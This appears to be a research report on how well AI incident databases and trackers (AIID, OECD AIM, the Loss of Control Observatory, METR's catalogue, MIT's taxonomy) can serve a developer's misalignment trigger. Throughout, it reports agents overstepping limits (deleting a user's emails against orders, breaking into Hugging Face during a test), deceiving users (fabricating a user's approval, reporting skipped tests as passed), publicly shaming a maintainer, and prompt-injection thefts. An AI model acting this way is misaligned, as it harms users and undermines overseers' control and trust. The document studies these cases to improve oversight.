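The labelling instructions may have changed again since the OECD described them. The page lists three categories, but the explanations on entries from 2026 also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". With more categories to choose from, the model could label fewer borderline stories as incidents even if the news stayed the same.

### Yue's emails in AIM

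AIM's entry for Yue's emails is dated 23 February 2026, while the AIID's editor created Incident 1542 in June. According to the AIID, the agent "attempted to delete" emails, but according to the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds. TechBriefly (2026) reported that more than 200 were deleted. Neither entry explains the difference. A trigger that requires actual loss might apply under AIM's version but not under the AIID's.

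Below the summary, AIM gives a short AI-generated explanation of why it labelled the event an incident or a hazard. For Yue's emails, the explanation is that the agent ignored a critical safety rule set by the user and deleted emails without consent, which amounted to harm to property and disruption of normal operations. This text is useful to someone looking for misalignment because it mentions the disobedience, which none of the fields do. But it only gives reasons why the story, as reported, fits the OECD's definition, and adds no evidence that the story is true.

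The fields are designed for people who study AI policy. They cover the AI principles at stake, the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the system's task. For Yue's emails, the people affected are "Workers" and "Business", the harm is "Economic/Property" and the task is "Goal-driven organisation". An official could use these fields to compare industries, but they don't record which model acted or what Yue had told it to do.

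Every AIM entry also carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The OECD states on its methodology page that it doesn't independently verify the information from news outlets. An AIM entry therefore wouldn't trigger a developer's promise to act on incidents "confirmed by the OECD".

### What one AIM incident stands for

On 27 March 2026, AIM recorded news of a Loss of Control Observatory study that had documented nearly 700 cases in which AI systems ignored instructions, evaded safeguards or deceived people. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* counts all of them as one incident. On 29 August, AIM recorded the Observatory's figures for July, which included more than 300 cases, nearly double June's number. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises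 Safety Concerns* also counts these as one incident.

The two entries add 2 to AIM's total but represent about 1,000 cases. They would also have added 2 if the Observatory had found only 100 cases, as long as newspapers had covered the findings. Under the AIID editors' guide, by contrast, such a study is an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying the individual cases. Any case that someone can identify and document could have its own incident ID.

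The March entry also shows how the vote between articles works. The models labelled 14 of its 15 articles as reporting an incident and one as reporting a hazard. The hazard article, from the website The Cool Down, was classified by the model as warning of future harm without reporting any so far. Two of the 14 incident votes came from Greek websites that had published an article under the same headline, so a widely reprinted story can have several votes.

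The March entry as a whole has the same explanation as its first article. In it, the risks that the cases pose to critical infrastructure and military applications are given as part of the reason for classifying the event as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, a risk to infrastructure would make the event a hazard. The incident label is still defensible because the study also reported emails deleted without permission, but part of the reasoning given for it is mistaken.

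AIM can also count one event several times. The Hugging Face breach first appears on 21 July, in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). It appears again a week later in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), which adds four more platforms. A third entry followed on 23 August, after Alabama had opened an investigation. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the breach with events involving models from Meta and Anthropic. The OECD warns that coverage lasting more than four days can produce such duplicates. The AIID has kept its twelve reports on the breach under one ID.

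AIM therefore counts news events. Suppose a developer promised to restrict its agent after three AIM incidents in two months. One break-in with enough follow-up coverage could trigger the restriction, while 300 separate cases of disobedience would not if they all appeared in the same study. The developer could fix this by reading the articles and counting the underlying events itself. It would then use AIM to find events quickly, which AIM does fairly well, but would leave AIM's totals out of the rule.

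### How AIAAIC differs

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC as the only incident databases meant to collect public information about AI harms and issues in general. People compile AIAAIC from public sources, as they do the AIID, but it also covers controversies and, as its full name suggests, algorithms and automation that may not count as AI.

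The wider scope could help a developer find a dispute about an agent's conduct before anyone has shown that the conduct caused harm. It also makes a raw count harder to use in a trigger, because the count may include controversies that provide no evidence of disobedience, such as a public argument about whether a company should have released a product.

### Scoring the records against the checklist

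The scores in the table are based mainly on the two databases' entries for Yue's emails and the Hugging Face breach. "Partly" means the information is incomplete, or appears only when the editor or language model happens to include it. The last column shows whether a developer could learn more by reading the linked reports.

| Need | AIID | AIM | Linked reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Partly: a field for systems, but often only a product name | Partly: no field, though the summary may name a model | Sometimes name the model, rarely its settings |
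| Instructions | Partly: a paraphrase | Partly: a paraphrase | Sometimes quote the exact words |
| Action | Partly: the outcome in a sentence or two | Partly: the outcome in a sentence or two | Sometimes give the steps in order |
| Human steering | Partly: the deployer, and any attack or test the editor mentions | Partly: any attack or test in the summary | Sometimes |
| Concealment | No field | No field | Sometimes |
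| Evidence | Partly: reports attached, but no rating of their strength | Partly: articles listed, but no rating of their strength | Show what the claim depends on |
| Dates | Partly: event and publication, but not when the developer learned of it | Partly: follows the news | Sometimes give all three |
| Severity | Partly: actual harm and who suffered it | Partly: type of harm, with little on what could have happened | Sometimes describe what prevented worse |
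| Number of uses | No | No | Only if the developer publishes it |

The AIID does better at identifying the model, though not reliably. For the Hugging Face breach, it lists both GPT-5.6 Sol and an "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", so readers can at least see that the models involved had not all been publicly identified. AIM's first entry on the breach mentions GPT-5.6 Sol. Its second refers only to two OpenAI models, and the explanation below calls the system ChatGPT, so a developer that relied on this entry could look for the fault in the wrong product.

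Sometimes the linked report doesn't identify the model either. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents run by a safety-testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried to exploit Epoch AI's website. The AIID recorded the event as Incident 1828. Epoch AI decided not to name the models because it hadn't independently verified which ones were involved. Its report is a detailed account by the organisation the agents targeted, but readers can't tell from it which developer would have to act.

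A user's exact instructions are easier to recover, if the developer opens the right article. Both databases only paraphrase what Yue told OpenClaw, and so does The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. TechBriefly quotes her message, including the words "don't action until I tell you to", so she was clearly giving an instruction and not just expressing a preference. But TechBriefly's article isn't attached to Incident 1542, so a developer that read only the AIID's source might never see it. Searching for other coverage takes a few minutes and can supply a fact the trigger depends on.

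Neither database has a field for a transcript. The AIID asks submitters for the full text of each report, so a conversation quoted in an article should survive even if the original page disappears. Screenshots are more likely to be lost, because the database stores only one image with each report's text. If a user posts ten screenshots of an agent's misconduct on a social network, the only complete copy may be the original post, which the user can delete.

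The breach began on 11 July, but AIM's three entries for it are dated 21 July, 28 July and 23 August. If a trigger's time limit ran from the date of an AIM entry, the developer could have three deadlines for one event. The AIID dates the breach to 11 July, though its editors may use the date of a lawsuit or an article when they can't establish when an event happened. An optional note sometimes explains the choice.

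Neither database records the number of uses, and reading more news coverage is unlikely to supply it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. A developer could get that figure for its own agent from its logs, but not for a rival's agent.

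## Trackers built to record misbehaving AI agents

The Loss of Control Observatory has its own record of Yue's deleted emails, compiled from 112 posts on X. According to its summary, the agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions. Because the Observatory selects events for the AI system's conduct, its records come closer to what a misalignment trigger needs than those of the AIID or AIM. METR's catalogue of agent incidents has the same focus. The main problem with both is how they choose cases. The Observatory uses language models to pick a few hundred posts out of millions, and METR publishes a few dozen cases that it found interesting or well described.

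### From millions of posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's software first searches X for posts that mention AI, contain either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used more than 1,000 keywords, mostly variations on 175 terms such as "bypass", "lie" and "without permission". The expressions of alarm include "yikes" and a skull emoji. This broad search also collects jokes, adverts and complaints about wrong answers, which later stages have to remove.

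The researchers require an image or link so they can see what the AI system wrote or did. A shared link opens the conversation on the chatbot company's own site, so the user can't doctor it, and it usually shows much more of the exchange than a screenshot. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they can show coding agents at work, which chatbot links can't.

Next, a cheap language model rates each post's signal as none, low, medium or high. It is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt, because keeping a borderline post does less damage at this stage than missing a relevant one.

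Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the text and images of each remaining post and scores it from 0 to 9. Irrelevant posts get 0, and posts that clearly show an ordinary error, misuse, or a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) get 1. Posts get 2 to 4 if they make claims without evidence or if an innocent explanation remains plausible. The researchers treat reports that score at least 5 as credible, then merge those that describe the same event.

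These were the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected from X | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed pre-screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Scheming-related incidents, after merging | 698 | 78% |

Almost three-quarters of the incidents have the lowest qualifying score:

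| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, with innocent explanations less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
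| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert | 0 |

Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a 5 can mean a partial screenshot of something serious or a full transcript of something trivial. A developer would want to investigate the first but perhaps just note the second.

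Claude also records details that are more useful than the score: the type of evidence, the model, the harm, the degrees of misalignment and covertness, and the text of any visible conversation. The AIID and AIM have no field for concealment or for a transcript. However, the researchers remove usernames before they look at the posts, which protects the people who wrote them but would make it harder for a developer to find the session in its logs without the link to the original post.

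### Merging posts about the same event

The number of incidents depends on how well the Observatory recognises posts about the same event. Its software first groups posts whose summaries use similar words, which reduced the 895 reports to 809 groups. It then merges groups that mention the same product and the same kind of action, together span no more than 60 days, and overlap at least slightly in wording, which left 690. A final review of every group with three or more posts split some and joined others, bringing the total to 698. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but they also list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so it is unclear how much of it a person did.

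The most important correction was merging the 112 posts about Yue's emails into one report, which accounts for 111 of the 197 reports removed between the last two stages. Without it, this one incident would have made up an eighth of the dataset.

Other corrections seem wrong. The review split five posts about the software platform Replit into five incidents. Two of the posts, written two months apart, describe the same deletion of a production database, two more concern a single wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The Observatory evidently dates incidents by when someone posted about them, so an old event can appear to be new.

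The Observatory may also have undercounted some incidents. Its review kept 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory as a single incident, although they were spread over 90 days, but split the Replit group partly because it spanned more than 60 days. If several users lost their files in the same way, the Observatory has counted those losses as one incident.

The researchers acknowledge that the true number of separate incidents could be slightly higher or lower than 698. An error of this size hardly affects the total, but it could matter a great deal to a developer that has promised to act after three incidents involving its product in one month. If one incident were mistakenly counted as two, the developer could reach that threshold after only two incidents.

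### How many of the 895 reports could be false

To choose a model for the scoring, the researchers had two human experts and nine language models score 52 posts. Each model scored every post three times. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It weights a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts reached 0.70 with each other. Their consensus was usually the mean of their two scores, but they discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with this consensus of the nine models, at 0.77.

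Claude's agreement with the average of two people's scores does not show that it judges these posts better than a person does. Averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks, so the average is easier to agree with than either person alone. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to pick the best model and to measure its performance, which slightly inflates its result. Finally, kappa gives partial credit for scores close to the right one, but a post counts as an incident only if it scores 5 or higher. Scoring a post 5 instead of 4 therefore lowers kappa very little but adds an incident.

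The bigger problem is that credible reports are rare. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for and posts that showed none, but in the real stream only about one screened post in 205 scored 5 or more. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flags even a tiny share of the other posts can produce as many false reports as true ones.

Suppose Claude wrongly gives a score of 5 or more to 0.25% of the posts it reads, or one in 400. The number of false reports would be

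183,420 × 0.0025 ≈ 459

which is about half of the 895. At an error rate of 0.49%, every one of them could be false.

The validation can't rule out an error rate as low as 0.25%. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant, a classifier with that error rate would have had an 88% chance of getting every one right. A perfect result on 52 irrelevant posts would only rule out error rates above about 5.6%, at 95% confidence. To rule out 0.25%, the researchers would have to check about 1,200 irrelevant posts and find no errors.

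The Observatory's own data partly limit how large the problem could be. In the first month, 31,159 posts passed pre-screening and yielded 65 incidents. Even if all 65 were false, the error rate that month was only about 0.21%, leaving duplicates aside. The same rate over the whole period would produce about 383 false reports, or 43% of the total. The average could have reached 0.25% only if Claude made mistakes more often later, perhaps because more people were posting screenshots of agents that only looked disobedient.

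A better test would take little work. Checking 100 of the 895 reports, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate the share of false ones to within about ten percentage points.

Some of the incidents are doubtful examples of scheming, even as the researchers describe them. In one, Google's coding tool Antigravity misinterpreted an instruction to clear a cache and deleted the contents of an entire drive, which sounds like a simple mistake. Another was manipulation by an outsider, who tricked an agent into sending him about $270,000 worth of crypto tokens. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that limited ability may explain the more severe harms in their data better than scheming does. A developer that used the total without checking the individual incidents would therefore count some events its trigger was not meant to cover.

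### Safeguards against false reports

The researchers anticipated four ways a report could mislead them: the transcript could be fake, the user could exaggerate, the behaviour could be an ordinary error, or it could come from an experiment. Most of their safeguards are in the instructions to Claude. Claude must give lower scores to promotions, scams, memes and jokes, where fakes are most likely. It must choose the lower score if it can't decide between two, and assume error if it can't tell scheming from error. Before giving a 7 or more, it must check whether a sceptical safety researcher who saw only that post would find it noteworthy.

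Claude must also give a score of 0 to behaviour that a user deliberately engineered, unless the AI system went further than the prompt led it to. Claude labels posts about experiments, and the researchers leave these out of the count. The researchers read the highest-scoring incidents and those showing behaviours of particular interest, and looked into the background of some.

These instructions probably remove a lot of bad reports. But because one model applies nearly all of them, they are likely to fail together. If Claude misreads a screenshot, it may misjudge the user's intent, the severity and the plausibility of an innocent explanation all at once. Claude also doesn't always follow the instructions. A post without a transcript should get a score of 0, yet the researchers' examples include an agent that published malicious software packages, for which the evidence was an email exchange.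 The researchers consider the exchange authentic, so making an exception might have been reasonable, but the instructions didn't allow it. Finally, 52 posts are too few to show whether Claude judges posts about Claude as strictly as posts about its rivals.

The researchers compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in Britain report suspected reactions to medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report, but a cluster of them is a reason to look more closely. The researchers suggest extra checks for more demanding uses, such as contacting the person who posted.

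### The rise from 65 incidents to 319

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed pre-screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues made these comparisons to find out whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour. If that were the whole explanation, incidents should also have grown by about 1.7 times. Instead, the share of screened posts that became incidents roughly tripled, from 0.21% to 0.61%. They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. After they controlled for the volume of both kinds of post, the remaining trend was about 27% a month, still far too strong to be chance.

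A constant rate of false reports can't explain the rise either. Even if every incident in the first month was false, the same error rate would have produced only about 112 false incidents from the 53,449 posts that passed pre-screening in the last month. More than 200 of that month's incidents would remain unexplained.

The researchers offer several explanations without choosing between them: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and changes in how models tend to behave. In the formula *n* = *N* × *p* × *d*, wider use would raise *N* and more reporting would raise *d*, but only *p*, the chance of misconduct in each use, matters for a misalignment trigger.

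Wider use of agents could account for much of the increase. The agent software OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and several models designed for agent work followed, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The number of posts on X is a poor measure of how much agent use grew, because people can give agents far more work without posting much more about it.

Reporting may also have changed. The last 32 days include the uproar over Yue's emails. The Observatory merged the posts about that event, but it couldn't correct for users who read about it and then posted their own screenshots.

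The researchers say they can't estimate a model's propensity to scheme without a denominator. The total also covers every company's models, so a developer would have to pick out the incidents involving its own models before comparing their number with how much those models are used.

### The "record" of July 2026

The Observatory's July figures became public in August 2026, after it shared them with the Guardian. AIM filed them as a single incident. July's total was a record, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) reported more than 1,600 incidents so far that year. It added that the Observatory thinks this is an underestimate, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X.

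Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned news digest, gives more exact numbers. It reports 306 incidents in July, 93.67% more than in June, which implies 158 in June. It also gives a total of 1,664 by August but, unlike Eastern Eye, doesn't limit this to 2026, so the two sources may differ on whether the total includes the last months of 2025.

The Observatory's July count of 306 was reported as a record, but it had already counted 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March. That period was one day longer than July, but its daily average was also slightly higher, at 10.0 compared with 9.9. The record may be for calendar months, since February and March could each have had fewer than 306 incidents if most of the 319 fell in late February and early March. The Observatory may also have changed its method and recounted the earlier months, or a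 headline writer may have added the word "record". The news reports don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

If the Observatory used the same method throughout, the count fell by about half between the end of winter and June, then returned to roughly its earlier level. The OECD's headline, "Record Surge", would then be misleading. A trigger set to go off when the monthly count nearly doubled would have done so in July, but one that required a new peak might not have.

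The jump from June to July is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent, but it could have come from wider use of agents or more reporting. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the publicity may have made people more willing to report what their own agents had done.

The newer cases also make transcripts harder to rely on. Daily News mentions agents that made up a user's consent or imitated a user's writing style to issue destructive commands. In an earlier incident collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed the site, and then claimed that the user had written the message. A screenshot of that session could appear to show the user giving permission. The developer would need a log of each message's origin to find out who wrote the approval.

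### METR's scales for overreach and deception

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is much smaller and doesn't depend on X. The June 2026 copy contains 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR includes public cases only if the source describes an individual incident in enough detail, and it leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour. It includes unprompted misconduct in capability tests, whereas the Observatory excludes all experiments.

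Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents (mostly developers' system cards), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and selected the most interesting after a quick review. The catalogue therefore can't show how common such behaviour is, and a rise in the number of incidents it lists shouldn't activate a trigger.

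Its main contribution is a pair of scales, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and one for deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). An agent that openly uses a password it was told not to use would rank higher for overreach, while one that skips a set of tests and reports that they passed would rank higher for deception.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it evades routine security or monitoring. At the top, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks overreach incidents by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception incidents by how hard the deception would have been to discover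 reliably.

A developer could use these tiers more directly than the Observatory's score, because they show which kind of safeguard an agent defeated and grade severity separately from the strength of the evidence. However, METR warns that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes incidents harder to grade. A high tier might rest on a few sentences in a system card, so a trigger that used the scale would need a separate test of the evidence.

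METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. METR also marks the incidents that were nearly severe enough to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs outside human control. It considers the agents far from able to sustain one against a determined effort to shut it down.

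This is reassuring about the misconduct METR knows of, provided developers monitor their agents. It is much weaker evidence that no agent has evaded monitoring, because an agent that successfully wiped its logs would probably never have reached the catalogue. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Developers can still test their own monitors by checking whether the monitors would have flagged each of the 44 cases.

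## Picking misalignment events out of the records

METR picked its 44 incidents because an agent had misbehaved in each of them. A developer using the AIID has to find such incidents itself among more than 1,800 incident IDs, many of which concern scams, deepfakes and other things that people did with AI. Filtering the records by labels that researchers have added is quicker than reading them all, but no label corresponds exactly to a misalignment-type event, so the developer still has to read the records that a filter returns.

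### Labels for harm and technical failure

CSET's harm taxonomy covers only a small part of the AIID. CSET says its team annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. That is about 16% of the IDs the AIID had reached by November 2026.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an early version of the CSET taxonomy, with a label that sounds like misalignment but covers more. Annotators could give the cause of an incident as "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator, and they did so for 45 of about 100 incidents. The label doesn't separate disobedience from a badly designed objective. For example, a hiring tool that marks down women fails to do what its designer intended, though it hasn't disobeyed anyone. The label does separate such cases from failures of "robustness", in which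 a change in the system's surroundings or inputs made it unsafe.

The later version focuses on harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm requires someone or something that suffered it, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Annotators also recorded whether the incident happened in a test and how closely a person was supervising. A developer could use these fields to find incidents involving unsupervised systems in ordinary use, but the labels might not distinguish an agent that deletes files on request from one that deletes them against orders.

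The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies incidents by the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure. When the AIID held just over 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with GMF labels, about a quarter. If nobody has labeled more since, the share is now about 10%. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common technical failure that annotators considered almost certain is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. This label might help an engineer fix a vision system, but outsiders can rarely tell what in a language model's training led it to break a rule. Paeth and colleagues also point out that GMF doesn't suit incidents without a technical failing, such as a person using a working system to make deepfakes.

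GMF's treatment of uncertainty is worth copying. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage from the report that supports it. A developer that sorted incidents the same way could later show why it did or didn't treat an incident as misalignment.

### MIT's labels for cause and own goals

MIT's labels cover many more records. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed 988 labelled incidents in late July 2026, about 61% of the IDs issued by then. By late November, the MIT AI Risk Repository reported that a pipeline of language models had classified the whole database.

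The causal taxonomy has three parts: whether the main cause was an AI system or a human, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A search for incidents that an AI system caused intentionally can also return cases that aren't misalignment, because "intentional" means only that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, whoever had the goal. One of MIT's examples is an AI system that someone has programmed to deceive.

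The published totals show how much else this search would return. Of the 988 incidents, 416 were intentional, and 289 had a human or "other" as the main cause. Even if all 289 were intentional, that would leave

416 − 289 = 127

intentional incidents with AI as the main cause, so the search would return at least 127 records.

At most eight of the 127 intentional, AI-caused incidents can be in subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the risk category closest to misalignment. The AIID page gives no count for 7.1 because it lists only the five largest subdomains. But the domain for AI safety, failures and limitations has 261 incidents, and 253 of them are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. That leaves eight for the other four subdomains together, including 7.1, or less than 1% of the labelled records. Many of the other 119 or more intentional,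 AI-caused incidents are presumably deepfakes, which a model made at a person's request.

The maximum of eight may not apply to the agents of 2026. The 988 records seem to lean towards older incidents. The share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and it was 42% in these records, compared with about half in the MIT AI Risk Repository's November data. The count for the full database could be higher. Readers can open the list of incidents in a category from the tracker's charts, so a developer should read the current list for 7.1 rather than rely on the total.

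A developer looking for misalignment events should search subdomain 7.3 as well as 7.1. The classifier has to choose one subdomain for each incident, even if the news report doesn't explain why the system failed. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread a request belongs in 7.3, and one that ignores a ban on deleting files belongs in 7.1. If the report mentions only the deletion, 7.3 is the natural choice because it covers any system that doesn't perform reliably.

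### What MIT's pilot can show

How reliable these labels are depends on how well a model applies them. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers separately labelled ten incidents from the AIID. They used five taxonomies, including MIT's causal and domain taxonomies and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The reviewers then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the agreed labels with those of eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time.

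The two experts often disagreed. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm, conventionally called "fair" agreement, and 0.56 for the EU risk level, called "moderate". If a trigger applied only to "severe" incidents, whether an incident set it off would depend heavily on who rated it. The developer could reduce this problem by defining "severe" with a threshold for financial loss, people affected or hours of disruption.

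Several models agreed with the experts' joint labels on severity, domain and cause at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though the experts' own agreement on severity was low. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on every taxonomy. But the researchers developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may be too optimistic. They plan to set some incidents aside for future checks.

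Ten incidents are enough to expose confusing instructions, but far too few to show that a classifier is accurate. If a model correctly labeled eight of ten randomly chosen incidents, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect score would only rule out accuracy below about 74%. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents between models as noise.

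The pilot provides even less evidence about misalignment. The researchers chose one incident from each of seven domains and one more from each of the three most common domains, so only two came from the domain that contains 7.1. If they drew those two at random from a pool like the one on the AIID page, the chance of including at least one own-goals incident was at most about 6%. The pilot almost certainly couldn't show whether the classifier recognises such incidents.

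The labels can also change without a new event. MIT plans to reclassify every report with a better model and new instructions, and its severity scale has grown from 10 types of harm in the pilot to 13 in November. A trigger based on the number of incidents in a category would have to specify a version of the tracker, or a software update could set it off.

### Signs of lost control

The Institute for Security and Technology designed its warning scale, the Loss of Control Risk Schema, around what an AI system does. Nobody has published schema labels for the AIID as a whole, so effectively none of the database's records have them.

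Analysts begin with a list of "indicators", behaviours that would be worrying if observed, such as deception, manipulation, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Documented evidence of one is an "indication". In its August analysis, the Institute for Security and Technology placed incidents at Level 2 when they had moved from a test environment into real systems and several indications were evidence of the same indicator. The level therefore describes a group of incidents better than a single record.

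The list still gives AIID readers useful terms, but an indicator can be present even if the system has broken no instruction. The institute counted Claude's access to three organisations' live systems as unauthorised acquisition of resources, although by Anthropic's account the prompt had set no limits on access. The schema has no category for mistakes by a test's designers.

### Sorting a batch by hand

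Because no filter does the job, someone has to read the records. Four questions help to separate misalignment from its neighbours:

1. Did the AI system itself take the important step, or did a person use it to do so?
2. Did an instruction or an obvious limit rule that step out?
3. Did an outsider trick the system into taking it?
4. Could the system see the instruction or limit at the time?

The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 is a good test case. Atherton placed 11 of its 148 new IDs in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, three of the 11, or 2% of the whole batch, describe an agent that went against instructions or limits: Yue's emails, the Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos Preview's posts about a sandbox exploit. The fuller accounts raise the number to four, but two of those are doubtful.

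| ID | Event | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| 1471 | An internal agent at Meta posted wrong advice without approval | Doubtful |
| 1497 | Hidden text in a Brazilian court petition tried to manipulate an AI tool | Manipulation |
| 1510 | Meta's support bot enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts | Manipulation or error |
| 1534 | A group allegedly used Gemini to make phishing sites | Misuse |
| 1542 | OpenClaw tried to delete Yue's emails despite commands to stop | Doubtful |
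| 1556 | A user's message in Morse code induced a trading bot to send $200,000 in tokens | Manipulation |
| 1578 | A ransomware operation driven by a language model targeted a database | Misuse |
| 1586 | An extortionist used AI to break into a cloud account | Misuse |
| 1587 | An AI-assisted security report allegedly led to the blocking of a firm's web domains | Error |
| 1604 | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Misalignment |
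| 1613 | Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites | Misalignment |

The seven cases of misuse, manipulation and error are clear enough from their titles, though a full record could complicate one or two. The support bot case is the least certain, because its title doesn't show whether the attackers deceived the bot or the bot had too much access.

The addition is Incident 1471, whose title mentions only that the agent's advice exposed sensitive data, which sounds like an ordinary error. According to the description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026), the agent also posted that advice to an internal forum "without approval". The Information reported that an engineer had used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and that the agent then answered it on the forum. The OECD's AIM entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data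 Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), calls the agent "rogue" in its opening words, so a keyword search would find this event more easily in AIM than in the AIID.

The case is doubtful because the breach of authority and the cause of the harm are separate. Posting without approval may have been disobedience, if anyone had told the agent to ask first, or it may just have been how the tool worked. The exposure happened because an employee acted on the agent's wrong advice. If the advice had been correct, posting it without approval would have been just as disobedient but would probably never have made the news.

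Incident 1613 stays on the list because of the model's public posts, which were misconduct if nobody asked for them. The sandbox escape, which the title emphasizes, was not disobedience, because the testers had instructed the model to get past the network restrictions and contact a researcher, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*. A developer that counted sandbox escapes as misalignment events would therefore include an action the testers had requested.

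Yue's case remains doubtful because the agent may have lost her first instruction and may not have received her later commands to stop, so the answer to the fourth question could be no.

The batch therefore contains between two and four misalignment-type events, or 1.4% to 2.7%. This is close to the 2% estimated from the titles, partly by luck. More importantly, no developer has more than one confirmed event. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have one case each, and nobody has identified the model behind OpenClaw in Yue's case. A company could learn of a single grave event from three months of AIID records, but they contain too few events for it to detect a rising count in its own products.

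This sort is also accurate only if the other 137 records contain nothing relevant, which depends on what "evident intent" means. At least four titles in Atherton's chatbot group describe a chatbot that exposed a child to harmful content, reinforced delusions or threats, or discouraged someone from seeking medical care. The developers surely didn't want this. If their general wish for a harmless product counts as evident intent, the upper figure doubles to eight, or 5.4%, but nearly every malfunction would then count too. A trigger is easier to apply if it requires a specific instruction or limit that the system crossed.

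### Seven agent failures from February to April

A change in the AIID's categories can easily look like a trend. In the previous batch of 109 new IDs, Atherton put seven in a group for failures of agents and workflow software and listed five cyberattacks separately. In the next batch, which was a third larger, a single group of 11 covers both. Counted the same way, the number fell from 12 to 11. Comparing the original seven with the 11 could wrongly suggest that agent incidents had risen by 57%.

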